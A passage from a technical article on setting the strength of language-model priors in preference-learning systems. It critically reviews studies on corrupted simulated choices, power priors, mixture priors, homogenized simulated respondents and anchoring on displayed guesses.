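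The priors were also centred far too high. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to score typical comments between 10% and 30%, many times the observed click rate. An error shared by all comments only partly cancels when the system ranks them. A comment scored at 20% starts with a mean of 21%, which falls to 5% if it gets four clicks from 200 impressions in a week. The system would then favour an equally good comment that it had never shown.

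### Corrupting the simulated choices

Bayley and colleagues tested what happens when a strong prior is wrong by deliberately corrupting simulated choices. They trained a linear bandit on the choices, as in the first warm-start study, then ran it on real answers to the surveys about COVID-19 vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations. Four language models supplied the choices. In one version, they flipped a share of the choices, so that the option the model had rejected became its preferred one. The table shows how much the simulated choices reduced regret compared with a cold start, for GPT-4o on the vaccine survey. Negative numbers mean that they increased regret.

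| Choices flipped | 1,000 simulated choices | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −5.0% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −19.5% | −32.4% |

Most of the gain remained when 30% of the choices were flipped, but almost none remained at 40%. Flipping a share p of the choices multiplies the average preference they express by 1 − 2p, so at 30% the preference is 0.4 times as strong but still in the right direction. The vaccine learner only has to predict which of two vaccines a person picks, so shrinking all its weights equally would not change its first predictions.

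When 50% of the choices are flipped, they contain no information about preferences. They still did harm, presumably because the learner gave chance patterns in them as much weight as patterns in real answers. Beyond 50%, the choices are evidence for the wrong preferences, and more rows make that evidence stronger. With 70% flipped, ten times as many rows made the loss four times as large.

In the other version, Bayley and colleagues replaced choices with random ones, and the warm start never did consistently worse than a cold start. They conclude that bandits tolerate uninformative errors better than biased ones. But with two options, a random replacement matches the original choice half the time. Replacing 70% of choices, the most they tried, is equivalent to flipping 35%, which was also harmless on the vaccine survey. Random replacement may have seemed less harmful only because it changed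 fewer choices.

The tolerance for errors depended on the model and the survey. With 10,000 choices from Qwen 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a 7.1% gain on vaccines became a 1.3% loss when 30% of the choices were flipped. On immigration, no model produced a clear gain with 10,000 choices, even when none were flipped. On holiday destinations, unflipped choices from Qwen 3 increased regret by 1.4% with 1,000 choices, 2.4% with 3,000 and 2.5% with 10,000, though the last figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

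Random flipping is also a lenient test for individuals because it spreads errors evenly across people. A language model is more likely to be wrong about particular groups in particular ways, as Bayley and colleagues acknowledge.

### The prior-error term

To explain when a warm start helps, Bayley and colleagues combine the prior's inaccuracy and its strength in one quantity:

B₀ = √[(θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ*)]

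Here θ₀ is the vector of weights learned from the simulated choices, θ* is the vector of true weights, and A₀ measures how much simulated data supports each weight. With a single weight, the prior error is √A₀ × |θ₀ − θ*|. If θ₀ is off by 0.5, ten simulated choices give a prior error of about 1.7, and 1,000 give 15.8. More simulated choices from a consistently biased model therefore make the prior error larger, because they increase A₀ without bringing θ₀ closer to θ*.

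The researchers then derive an upper limit on regret after T rounds. Leaving out logarithms and the number of features, it is proportional to

(β + B₀) × √T

where β measures the randomness in real feedback. A cold start has a limit of the same form. It begins with all weights at zero and A₀ equal to the identity matrix, so its prior error is the length of the true weight vector, ‖θ*‖. They infer that a warm start should help if its prior error is below ‖θ*‖.

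This inference compares two upper bounds, and the method with the smaller upper bound can still have the higher regret. Bayley and colleagues note that a proof would also need lower bounds. The warm-start bound applies only if the exploration bonus multiplier, α, is at least as large as the prior error. The experiments used α = 10, but the estimated prior errors were between 27 and 62, so the theorem does not cover these experiments.

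The condition is also much too strict to explain the results. With one weight and many rows, flipping a share p of the choices produces a prior error of roughly 2p × √A₀ × |θ*|. With 10,000 rows, this exceeds |θ*| once p passes 0.5%, yet on the vaccine survey the warm start was still ahead when 40% of the choices were flipped.

The prior error ranked language models better. Bayley and colleagues estimated it for each model by using weights fitted to the real survey answers in place of θ*. The table pairs each estimate with the reduction in regret from 10,000 uncorrupted choices.

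| Model | Vaccines: prior error | Reduction | Immigration: prior error | Reduction | Holidays: prior error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 11.5% | 56.2 | 0.5% | 26.9 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.2 | 10.6% | 59.2 | −1.4% | 28.2 | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.0 | 9.5% | 57.1 | 0.0% | 28.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 62.3 | 7.1% | 56.9 | 0.2% | 28.9 | −2.5% |

On all three surveys, models with a smaller prior error had a larger reduction. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so three perfect matches are unlikely to be luck, although the differences on immigration are smaller than their margins of error. The pattern does not hold between surveys, since Qwen 3 had its largest prior error on vaccines, where it helped, and its smallest on holidays, where it did harm. The researchers did not estimate ‖θ*‖, so the figures don't include the threshold that is supposed to separate help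 from harm.

Calculating the prior error also requires data on people's actual choices, which a warm start is meant to make unnecessary. A company that ran a small pilot survey could use the answers to choose between two language models, but it could also fit a population prior to them.

### Answers placed in the prompt

A simpler system has no explicit prior. It gives the language model the person's profile and past answers and asks it to predict the next choice. The predictions still depend on the model's general expectations about people, but there is no k that a designer can inspect or adjust. Instructing the model to give more weight to the person's answers might change the predictions by any amount.

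Arcanjo and colleagues compared this approach with their own Bayesian learner, using the same language model, profiles and choices for both. The prompted predictions were never significantly more accurate than the Bayesian learner's. Before seeing any choices, they were less accurate on six of the seven surveys, significantly so for London travel and credit cards. As choices accumulated, they fell further behind on four surveys, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, they improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started lower.

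In the beer survey, both methods predicted 48% of choices correctly at the start, so the later gap in accuracy came from how they used the shoppers' answers. A stronger language model might use the answers better, but its implicit prior would still have no parameter for setting its strength.

Handa and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4 in their study of news preferences. When participants answered the questions that OPEN had chosen, a Bayesian learner scored higher than GPT-4 did after reading the conversation. The score may exaggerate the difference because it measures gains from each method's starting accuracy. If GPT-4 could already guess which articles were popular, that would lower its score.

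One participant who had answered GPT-4's open-ended questions complained that the chatbot missed much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Handa and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the model relying too heavily on its prior expectations.

Capstick and colleagues tested more directly whether a model updates by Bayes' rule. They inferred the weights implied by GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions before and after it saw 25 examples in the prompt, and compared the change with what Bayes' rule would produce. The two agreed closely on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset. On two other datasets, the model's predictions after the examples no longer resembled those of a linear model, so the comparison was not meaningful. The data are medical and the model is old, but the results show that agreement with Bayes' rule on one task does not guarantee agreement on another.

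*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) found that conventional bandits given text as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) could match or beat methods based on language model calls, at much lower cost. The language model did better on some artificial film recommendation tasks where the reward depended on the text. In one of those tasks, another language model call determined the reward, which may have favoured the language model.

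Prompts can still contribute information that a choice model has no feature for, such as a remark that trains make someone ill. But the designer must not count an answer twice, once in the prompt that produces the prior and again as feedback. Arcanjo and colleagues avoid this by eliciting the prior before any choices are made, then using the choices only to update it with Bayes' rule.

### Setting the strength separately

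The most direct remedy is to take only the language model's best guess and set the strength of the prior separately. For a rate, the designer keeps the mean μ and uses Beta(kμ, k(1 − μ)) with a chosen k. If the model gives Beta(800, 200) for how often a user likes short answers, the designer keeps only the mean of 80%, and k = 5 makes the prior Beta(4, 1). For utility weights, the designer can use a fixed, broad normal distribution centered on the model's estimates, as in Agentic-Priors. A broad prior limits the damage from a bad guess but doesn't eliminate it, as the results for Chinese car buyers showed.

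With simulated choices, the designer can discount the data instead. Statisticians call this a power prior. It raises the likelihood of the simulated choices to a power δ between 0 and 1:

prior ∝ p₀(β) × [likelihood of the simulated choices]^δ

Here p₀ is a vague starting distribution. A simulated choice counts as much as a real one at δ = 1 and is ignored at δ = 0. N simulated choices count as about δN real ones, so a designer who wants them to count as k real choices sets δ = k/N. For example, 10,000 simulated choices count as about five real ones when δ = 0.0005. In a linear bandit, this means multiplying the simulated part of both records by δ, the same weighting that Pershin and colleagues apply to each synthetic row.

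Discounting simulated choices is better than simulating fewer of them. A thousand choices at full weight and 10,000 at a weight of 0.1 give the prior the same strength, but the larger set averages out more of the random variation in the model's answers. Bayley and colleagues varied only the number of choices, so their results with 1,000 probably understate how well a discounted prior of the same strength could perform when the simulated choices are accurate.

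### Priors that give way to contrary answers

Any fixed strength is a compromise between users who fit the prior and users who don't. A mixture with a vague component adapts to each:

p(β) = (1 − ε) × p_LLM(β) + ε × p_vague(β)

The designer chooses ε, the probability that the language model's prior is unsuitable for this person. Let m_LLM and m_vague be the probabilities that the two components gave to the person's answers before seeing them. After the answers, the language model's component has a weight of

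(1 − ε) m_LLM / [(1 − ε) m_LLM + ε m_vague]

Suppose the model's prior for whether a user likes short answers is Beta(8, 2), and the vague component is Beta(1, 1) with weight ε = 0.2. If the user says yes once and no four times, that sequence is 8.3 times as probable under the vague component as under Beta(8, 2). The weight of Beta(8, 2) falls from 80% to 32%, and the estimate drops to 39%, compared with 60% for Beta(8, 2) alone. If the user says yes four times and no once, the weight rises to 89% and the estimate is 79%, almost the same as without the vague component. Medical statisticians use similar mixtures when they borrow data from earlier trials.

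With a single mixture for all of a person's weights, the learner might abandon good guesses about price and comfort just because an otherwise typical person dislikes trains. A separate mixture for each weight avoids this, but it takes more computation and needs answers that reveal each weight.

Capstick and colleagues propose using the Bayes factor, m_LLM/m_vague, to choose between an elicited prior and an uninformative one. It favoured the elicited prior on all their datasets. The result depends on how vague the alternative is, because an extremely wide prior gives a low probability to almost any set of answers. The Bayes factor can therefore favour a poor prior from a language model when the alternative is unreasonably wide.

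A conflict check needs no alternative. It measures how surprising the answers are under the prior itself. Under Beta(8, 2), the chance of one yes or fewer in five answers is 2.3%, low enough to suggest that the prior does not fit this user. For a normal prior, the usual measure is

z = (average of the person's answers − prior mean) / √(τ² + σ²/n)

If the prior is right, z falls outside ±1.96 for 5% of users. When a user's z is far from zero, a learner could widen the prior for that user or ask more questions.

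The share of users whose answers conflict with the prior also tests the prior's strength. In the earlier example, the prior should be worth one answer but has a spread 16 times too small. After ten answers from each user, it would conflict with about 55% of users. A designer could then widen the prior until the share fell to about 5%, without relying on the language model's estimate of its own uncertainty. This requires answers from early users, whose preferences would be inferred with the badly set prior in the meantime.

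### Adjusting the weight during learning

Pershin and colleagues tried to automate the adjustment. As well as supplying synthetic rows for the options that the learner did not show, their language model predicts the reward of the option shown, which the system can compare with the outcome. It keeps a running average of the squared error:

Eₜ = 0.95 × Eₜ₋₁ + 0.05 × (predicted reward − observed reward)²

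The weight of each new synthetic row then depends on this average:

wₜ = 0.3 × exp(−10 × Eₜ)

The adjustment did not help. In the news test, regret was 33 with the adjustment, 32 without a language model, and 26 with a constant weight of 0.1, though each figure comes from a single run.

The researchers blame the formula for cutting the weight too sharply. But they report that the running error settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which gives a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, higher than the constant 0.1. If the weight was the cause, it was more likely too high in the adjusted version than too low.

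Squared error was also a poor measure of whether the model's predictions reflected anything about the readers. In about 38% of rounds, the five candidates included an article the reader had clicked, so a random pick would be a clicked article about 8% of the time. A model that predicted 8% for every article would have an average squared error of about 0.07, well within the observed range. A better test would compare the model's error with the error from this constant prediction and add weight only for the improvement.

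The constant weight has a different problem. Each round adds one real row and four synthetic rows weighted at 0.1, so the synthetic data always make up 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the total weight. An ordinary prior loses influence as real data accumulate, but this share stays the same, and so does the effect of any consistent bias. Pershin and colleagues also describe weights that shrink over time, such as 0.1 × exp(−t/50), but did not report testing them. With four synthetic rows a round, those weights would add up to about 20 answers' worth of data in total, so the synthetic share would shrink as real feedback accumulated.

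### Questions the learner does not ask

The calculations so far take the answers as given, but many learners choose their own questions, so the prior also affects which answers they collect. OPEN, for example, picks the question that should most reduce the entropy of its beliefs about the weights. For a normal prior on one weight and a question that reveals it with normal noise, the expected reduction is ½ ln(1 + 1/k), where k is the number of answers the prior is worth. This equals 0.35 when k is 1 and 0.002 when k is 256. If the prior deserved the weight of one answer but got the weight of 256, the learner would underrate the question's usefulness by a factor of nearly 180. The order of questions would not change if the prior were equally overconfident about every weight. But if it were overconfident only about, say, a retired man's lack of interest in technology, the learner would ask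 about everything else first and might never find out that he reads mostly about technology.

A strong prior can also keep a bandit from collecting the feedback that would correct it. In the linear bandit with one feature, 1,000 simulated choices reduce the exploration bonus from 1 to 0.03, so the learner is less likely to show an option that did poorly in those choices. On Naver Webtoon, both priors from the language model concentrated impressions on fewer comments than the uniform prior did. Under the conversion formula, a comment scored at 5% starts with a mean of 7%, and one scored at 30% starts at 31%. The lower-scored comment will seldom appear among the ten on display, so it has few chances to get the clicks that would correct its score.

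The survey experiments did not test this effect. Arcanjo and colleagues revealed people's recorded choices in random order, regardless of the prior. In the vaccine test by Bayley and colleagues, the survey had already fixed the questions, and there were only two options, so each outcome showed which one the person preferred. Both studies may therefore understate the harm from an overconfident prior in a system that chooses what to ask or show. A designer can reduce this harm by using a wider prior for choosing questions than for making predictions, or by choosing some questions at random.

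## Bias and the loss of differences between people

An overconfident prior most harms users whose preferences are far from its guess, so it matters whether language models misjudge some people more than others. Suppose a model estimates what travellers would pay to save an hour. It could estimate an average of 40 francs when the true average is 30. It could get the average right but exaggerate the gap between rich and poor travellers. Or it could get both right but give nearly the same estimate for every rich traveller, when some would pay 20 francs and others 80.

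A few real answers from other people will show that the model's average is wrong, but correcting the model's differences between groups takes answers from each group. A learner with a wide enough prior can allow for differences between individuals without describing them.

### Whose views the averages reflect

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received 31 facts about each person, including country, age, education and 21 personal values, then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

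The average simulated answer differed from the average real answer by 0.44 standard deviations with Gemini and 0.50 with GPT-5-mini. Both models overstated people's interest in politics, support for income redistribution and willingness to take responsibility for climate change, and understated how religious they were. In the survey, 20% of people had no interest in politics, but the models gave that answer 0.1% of the time. Both models' average answers on life satisfaction were almost exactly right.

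Suchecki and Florès note that this fits earlier evidence that models favour socially desirable answers and that some models trained on human feedback lean left. But a single correction for political leaning would not work. Gemini understated people's trust by 0.56 standard deviations, while GPT-5-mini overstated it by 0.49. The two models also erred in opposite directions on whether immigrants make a country a better place to live.

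By the formula for comparing guesses with surveys, a guess that misses the average by half a standard deviation is about as useful as a survey of four people. These questions were about attitudes, and a model may do better or worse at predicting what people will pay for.

### Stereotypes

Models can also rely too heavily on the facts they have about a person. The 31 facts explained 19% of the variance in the human answers. In the simulated answers, the variance explained by these facts equaled 62% of the human variance with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Both figures would have been close to 19% if the models had relied on the facts only as much as the human data justified.

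The models relied most on facts that resembled the question. Believing in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about income redistribution, but only 14% of that in people's answers, where country was the best predictor. Similarly, if a user mentions caring about nature, the model's prior might greatly overstate their interest in electric cars.

Language models predict some group differences incorrectly. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated responses with a survey's actual results. For three of the four group comparisons, the simulations correctly predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.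 They also missed a real difference between city and county residents.

A stereotype can override a stated fact. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, wrote love stories about a nurse. The model made the nurse female by default, sometimes even after an opening that mentioned the nurse and "his partner".

Adding facts to profiles can make a model's answers match the population less well. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 about abortion on behalf of American survey respondents. When the profiles gave only sex, race and education, the most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they also gave religion, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Both sets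 of profiles described the same population, so the overall result should not have changed. In the real survey, half of respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second. A designer can run a similar check on a preference learner by averaging its personalised priors over a realistic mix of users and comparing the result with the prior for a user with no profile.

### Policy choices in three countries

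In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) studied choices, which are closer to what a preference learner uses. Their data came from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had picked one policy proposal from each of 20 pairs. For each choice, a language model received the person's age, sex and position on a numerical left–right scale, then picked one of the same two proposals.

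In Chile, the researchers tested nine open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, each at three levels of randomness. The models' choices agreed with the matched person's 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers then repeated the task with three of the models in France and Brazil. Agreement was 65% to 69% in France and 57% to 64% in Brazil, but the proposals differed between countries, so these percentages are not comparable across countries.

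Simple predictions from human data were more accurate than those of the three language models. The models correctly predicted 53% to 61% of the Chilean participants' last two choices. Always picking the proposal that was more popular in people's first 18 choices was right 68% of the time, and adding demographic details raised this to 69%.

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 17% to 31% of the models' choices in Chile and 12% to 30% in France and Brazil, even with randomness switched off. Alamdari and colleagues' warm-start procedure presents each pair in both orders for this reason.

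Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured variety by using the choices to place people and proposals on two-dimensional maps, with separate maps for real and simulated people. They lined up the proposals across the maps and compared how widely the people were scattered. The simulated people had 0.4% to 6.2% of the human variance in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. When the researchers refitted the maps from different random starting points, the simulated variance was lower than the human variance in all 270 comparisons.

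The political divisions depended much more on the prompt. The original prompt gave a number for the person's left–right position without saying which end of the scale was left. The researchers added labels for "extreme left" and "extreme right" and repeated the test with Qwen3-32B. The table shows the effects, averaged over both orders of the proposals in the first two rows and for the original order only in the last two.

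| Effect of labelling the scale | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed | 28.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Gain in agreement with the matched person | 4.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Correlation with real left–right divisions | −0.44 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.77 |
| Share of human variance | 6.2% → 1.6% | 10.3% → 28.1% | 3.1% → 18.5% |

Without the labels, the simulated Chilean left tended to favour proposals that the real Chilean right favoured. Adding the labels corrected the direction but made the division about 2.7 times as large as among real Chileans. Variety fell further in Chile, and the increases in France and Brazil did not hold when the order of the proposals was swapped. The gains in agreement in those two countries also came entirely from the original order. A prompt can therefore make simulated groups differ in the right direction without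 making the individuals within them as varied as real people.

Some of the missing variety follows from the design. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that with randomness turned off, the model must give two people of the same age, sex and political position the same answer to the same pair. Some of the scatter among humans is also noise, because 20 choices locate a person only roughly on the map. The human map correctly predicted about 66% of the held-out choices, slightly fewer than popularity alone, so it may contain little information about individuals that would help a learner.

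### Where the differences are largest

A model that understates differences between people may still show which groups vary most. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this with 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories who had rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 10 in the World Values Survey. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, predicted each person's most likely rating from their answers to dozens of other questions.

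Within income groups, the models' predictions varied less than the real ratings, with average standard deviations of 0.86 to 1.64 compared with 2.17, a reduction of 24% to 60%. But the models slightly exaggerated the differences between income groups. Average satisfaction rose by 0.239 to 0.284 points per income step in the predictions, compared with 0.217 among real people.

The predictions largely reproduced which groups had more varied ratings. Among the ten income groups, real ratings varied most in the lowest, where the standard deviation was 45% above average. Claude's predictions also varied most there, with a standard deviation 58% above their own average. In the seventh group, the real figure was 15% below average and Claude's was 17% below. The match was worse in the top group, where the real figure was about average and Claude's was 22% above. In all six models' predictions, as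 in the real data, ratings varied more among unemployed people than among employed people.

This pattern could help set the width of a prior. If a model shrinks the standard deviation of every group by the same factor, a designer can estimate that factor from a small survey and then give wider priors to groups that vary more. Powdthavee's results suggest this correction would be only approximate, since statistical tests rejected an exact match with the human pattern for all six models.

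Powdthavee also fitted ordinary regression models to the real ratings. The models' predictions for people left out of the fitting also varied too little and largely preserved the pattern across income groups. Some loss of variation may therefore be normal in predictions, whether or not a language model makes them.

### Imitating particular people

More information about each person can restore variety. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used three open models to build digital twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Each twin simulates a particular person based on that person's earlier answers. The most detailed twins drew on up to 766 facts and answers about a person, and the researchers tested them on 183 other questions.

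Across all the versions tested, the standard deviation of the twins' answers averaged 88% to 107% of that of the human answers, depending on the model. The twins matched the ranking of people less closely than they matched this spread. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.39 to 0.43, and the best version reached 0.59.

Earlier digital twins did worse. In a set of 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, which Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, the correlation was about 0.20, and the twins varied less than the real people on 154 of 164 measures. Those studies used the Twin-2K-500 data, which also supplied Wang and colleagues' personas. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel's questions reveal more about individuals. In the European study, where the models had only 31 facts, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.26.

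### Why simulated people are so alike

Researchers who use language models to simulate people often do not check whether the simulated people differ from each other as much as real people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 such studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data, and all of these checked the averages. Only nine checked the variety, and seven of those found too little.

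One proposed cause is gaps in the training data. Rios-Sialer points out that this data underrepresents or misrepresents minorities, and that models then reproduce common patterns more faithfully than rare ones.

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a model would give uniform answers even if its data were perfect. Suppose a share p of a group holds view A and the rest hold view B. If a model answers A with probability q, it matches a randomly chosen member with probability

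qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When more than half of a group would answer A, the model matches more people the more often it answers A, so it gets the most matches by always answering A. In a group split 60 to 40, always giving the majority answer matches 60% of people, while giving the two answers in their true proportions matches only 52%. With any number of possible answers, a model rewarded for matches should therefore always give each group's most common answer.

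Their data are consistent with this. They divided respondents to a 2020 American survey into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. In about 40% of the subgroups, more than 95% of people gave the same answer on abortion, while GPT-4 gave one answer a probability above 95% in about 80% of them. On immigration, the figures were about 30% for the respondents and nearly 100% for GPT-4. The subgroups averaged only 16 respondents, so some were unanimous by chance, and the true difference is probably larger.

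However, language models first learn by predicting text, usually scored by log-loss, which does not reward the majority answer in this way. For the group split 60 to 40, a forecast of 60% has an average log-loss of 0.67, while a forecast of 99% has a worse one of 1.85. Training on text should therefore preserve a minority view roughly in proportion to how often it appears. This also counts against the claim by Wu and colleagues that what they call the "average persona" comes from this stage of training.

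The argument better fits the later stage of training, when developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which models' outputs varied less after this stage. Suchecki and Florès cite similar evidence but caution that it does not establish what caused the compression in their own results.

The prompt can also hide differences between people. Powdthavee asked for the single most likely rating, which leaves out less likely ones. Asking again recovers little of the missing variation. When Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 people, the variation between runs was 12% of the human variation that the 31 facts left unexplained.

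### How much best guesses should vary

The law of total variance shows how much variety a prior needs and where it should come from. For a preference β and information x about a person,

Var(β) = Var(E[β | x]) + E[Var(β | x)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the correct best guesses across people. The second is the average variance that remains around each guess. If a few facts explain 19% of the variance between people, correct guesses should have 19% of the human variance, and the prior's variance around each guess should account for the other 81%. A model with no information about individuals should give the same guess for everyone.

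Low variance among guesses is therefore not a fault in itself, and human-like variance can be one. If guesses have a correlation of r with the truth, they should have r² times the human variance. If their standard deviation is s times the human one and their average is right, their expected squared error, as a share of the human variance, is

1 + s² − 2rs

Guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 1. The table applies these formulas to the average results from the European study (the first two rows) and the German one. The figures are approximate because correlation and spread vary by question.

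| Model | Correlation with the person | Actual share of human variance | Correct share | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 87% | 8% | 1.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.26 | 62% | 7% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.43 | 98% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.43 | 78% | 18% | 1.03 |
| Ministral-14B | 0.39 | 114% | 15% | 1.31 |

By this calculation, all five models' guesses varied too much. Assigning everyone the true average, if it were known, would have produced less error on this measure. The guesses still contained useful information. Multiplying each guess's distance from the average by r/s, about 0.44 for Qwen3-30B, would reduce that model's error from 1.13 to 0.81. Estimating r and s requires some real answers, but without this correction, simulations that look realistic can be poor predictions of individuals' answers.

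The low variance in the three-country figures does not by itself show that the models' guesses were too similar. The models had three facts about each person, and in Chile, adding demographic details improved predictions by less than one percentage point over popularity alone. Correct guesses based on so little information should have been similar for most people, although political position may have justified more variety than age and sex did.

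Compression becomes a problem when a designer treats simulated people as a sample of real ones. A population prior fitted to the simulated answers has the same spread as those answers, so it leaves out most of the second term. If that spread had 0.4% to 10.5% of the true variance, the prior would be roughly 10 to 250 times too strong. Agentic-Priors avoids this problem by setting the spread separately.

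Simulated answers can also be too strongly correlated with one another. Suchecki and Florès calculated that nearly ten independent dimensions would account for the variety in real people's 15 answers, compared with about five for each model's. This implies a typical correlation between two answers of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. Random inconsistency in people's answers lowers the human correlation, so the real gap may be smaller. A learner whose prior overstates these correlations would infer too much from each answer, for example by assuming that someone who cares about the climate must also trust strangers.

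### What happens to unusual people

Suppose the model ranks everyone perfectly, but its simulated people have 5% of the true variance. Their standard deviation is then √0.05, or about 0.22, times the true one. The model places a person who is really two standard deviations above the mean at about 0.45, an error of 1.55 standard deviations. It places a person who is really half a standard deviation above the mean at 0.11, an error of 0.39.

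Each person's error is 78% of their distance from the mean. If preferences follow a normal distribution, the 32% of people more than one standard deviation from the mean account for 80% of the total squared error. The 5% who are more than two standard deviations away account for 26%.

How long the error lasts depends on the prior's spread around its guess. Suppose the noise in one answer has the same variance as the true differences between people, and the unusual person gives ten answers that average 2. If the designer sets the prior's variance to the 95% of the true variance that the simulated people lack, the estimate moves from 0.45 to 1.85. If the designer instead uses the simulated people's own variance, which is 5% of the true variance, the estimate reaches only 0.96.

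Perfect ranking is a generous assumption. If the guesses were the best possible given the available information and had 5% of the variance of true preferences, their correlation with the truth would be only 0.22. For people two standard deviations above the mean, the average guess would be only 0.10 standard deviations above it. Most of the error therefore falls on unusual people, even with the best possible guesses, because they can't be identified from the available information. A population prior based on real choices has the same limitation, but it is more likely to be wide enough for unusual people's answers to correct it.

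There is little direct evidence on unusual people. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that adding personal information raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the third of questions that were hardest to answer without it, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. This suggests that personal information helps most when typical answers are wrong, but they did not group people by how unusual they were. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites one study in which language models followed uncommon preferences less reliably and another in which AI shopping agents concentrated their purchases on a few products. Neither finding concerns a learner that updates a prior with a person's answers.

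The main results for the preference learners discussed so far are averages over users or segments. On Naver Webtoon, for instance, the gender-based prior could raise clicks overall while serving readers worse if their tastes are unusual for their gender. Arcanjo and colleagues' surveys would allow a more direct test of this because they include several choices from each person. Researchers could rank people by how improbable their choices were under a population prior fitted to other respondents, then compare log-loss after each answer for the most and least typical people.

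## When people see the model's guess before they answer

Using Bayes' rule to learn from a person's answer assumes that the answer's probability can depend on the person's tastes but not on what the learner guessed beforehand. This assumption was safe in the survey tests of Arcanjo and colleagues because the respondents had answered long before anyone elicited a prior.

Once a product displays the model's guess, it is no longer safe to treat the user's answer as independent of that guess. If seeing the guess moves the answer towards it, the learner counts part of its own prior as new evidence. An assistant might reveal its guess by starting with "short answers" already switched on, showing a new user a draft profile to confirm, or asking, "Since you like trains, shall I leave out flights?" *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that language model platforms already let users read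 and delete the memories stored about them.

### An error that more answers do not remove

Suppose a user rates how much technical detail they want from 0 to 100. Let θ be the rating they would give without seeing a guess, and g the guess on the screen. In a simple model, the guess pulls every answer by a share a:

answer = (1 − a) × θ + a × g + noise

If a person's true taste (θ) is 20, the model's guess (g) is 80 and the pull of the guess (a) is 0.25, their answers will average 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35, which is 15 points too high. Asking again averages out the noise but doesn't reduce this error, because the guess influences each new answer as much as the last. In general the error is a × (g − θ), so it is zero when the guess is right and grows with the distance between the guess and the person's true taste.

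The table shows the learner's average estimate in this example when the prior has the same weight as one answer. In the last row, the system updates the guess on the screen to its latest estimate after every answer.

| What the user sees | After 1 answer | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guess | 50 | 25 | 21 |
| The original guess of 80 | 58 | 39 | 35 |
| The latest estimate | 58 | 31 | 22 |

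Updating the displayed guess lets the error shrink, though more slowly than if the user saw no guess. This assumes that people respond to the current guess and forget the earlier ones.

Pulling answers toward the model's guess also makes the guess's error harder to detect. Suppose the prior and the noise in one answer both have a standard deviation of 25. Ten unaided answers averaging 20 would lie 2.3 standard errors from the guess, enough for the conflict check to flag this user. If seeing the guess raised that average to 35, the distance would be only 1.7 standard errors, and the learner would treat the prior as adequate. A designer who scored the guess against these answers would also find an error of 45 points when the true error is 60.

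### Ratings and prices

Recommender systems have displayed predicted ratings for decades, and the best measurements of how a displayed prediction shifts people's answers come from them. In an experiment from *Is seeing believing?* by Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), people re-rated films. They largely repeated their old ratings when they saw no prediction. When they saw a "predicted" rating one point above or below the old one, their new ratings moved in the same direction. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) built on this experiment.

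Those people were remembering films, and a weak memory might be easy to sway, so Adomavicius and colleagues collected ratings straight after the experience. In their first study, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Most also saw a rating of 1.5 or 4.5 that the researchers had chosen but presented as the system's prediction for them. In the second study, 197 people watched a show chosen by a working recommender, and some saw its prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points. In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions shifted by up to 1.5 points.

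The estimate of a is the gap between the two groups' ratings divided by the gap between the numbers they saw. In the last two rows, the ratings are differences from the system's true prediction.

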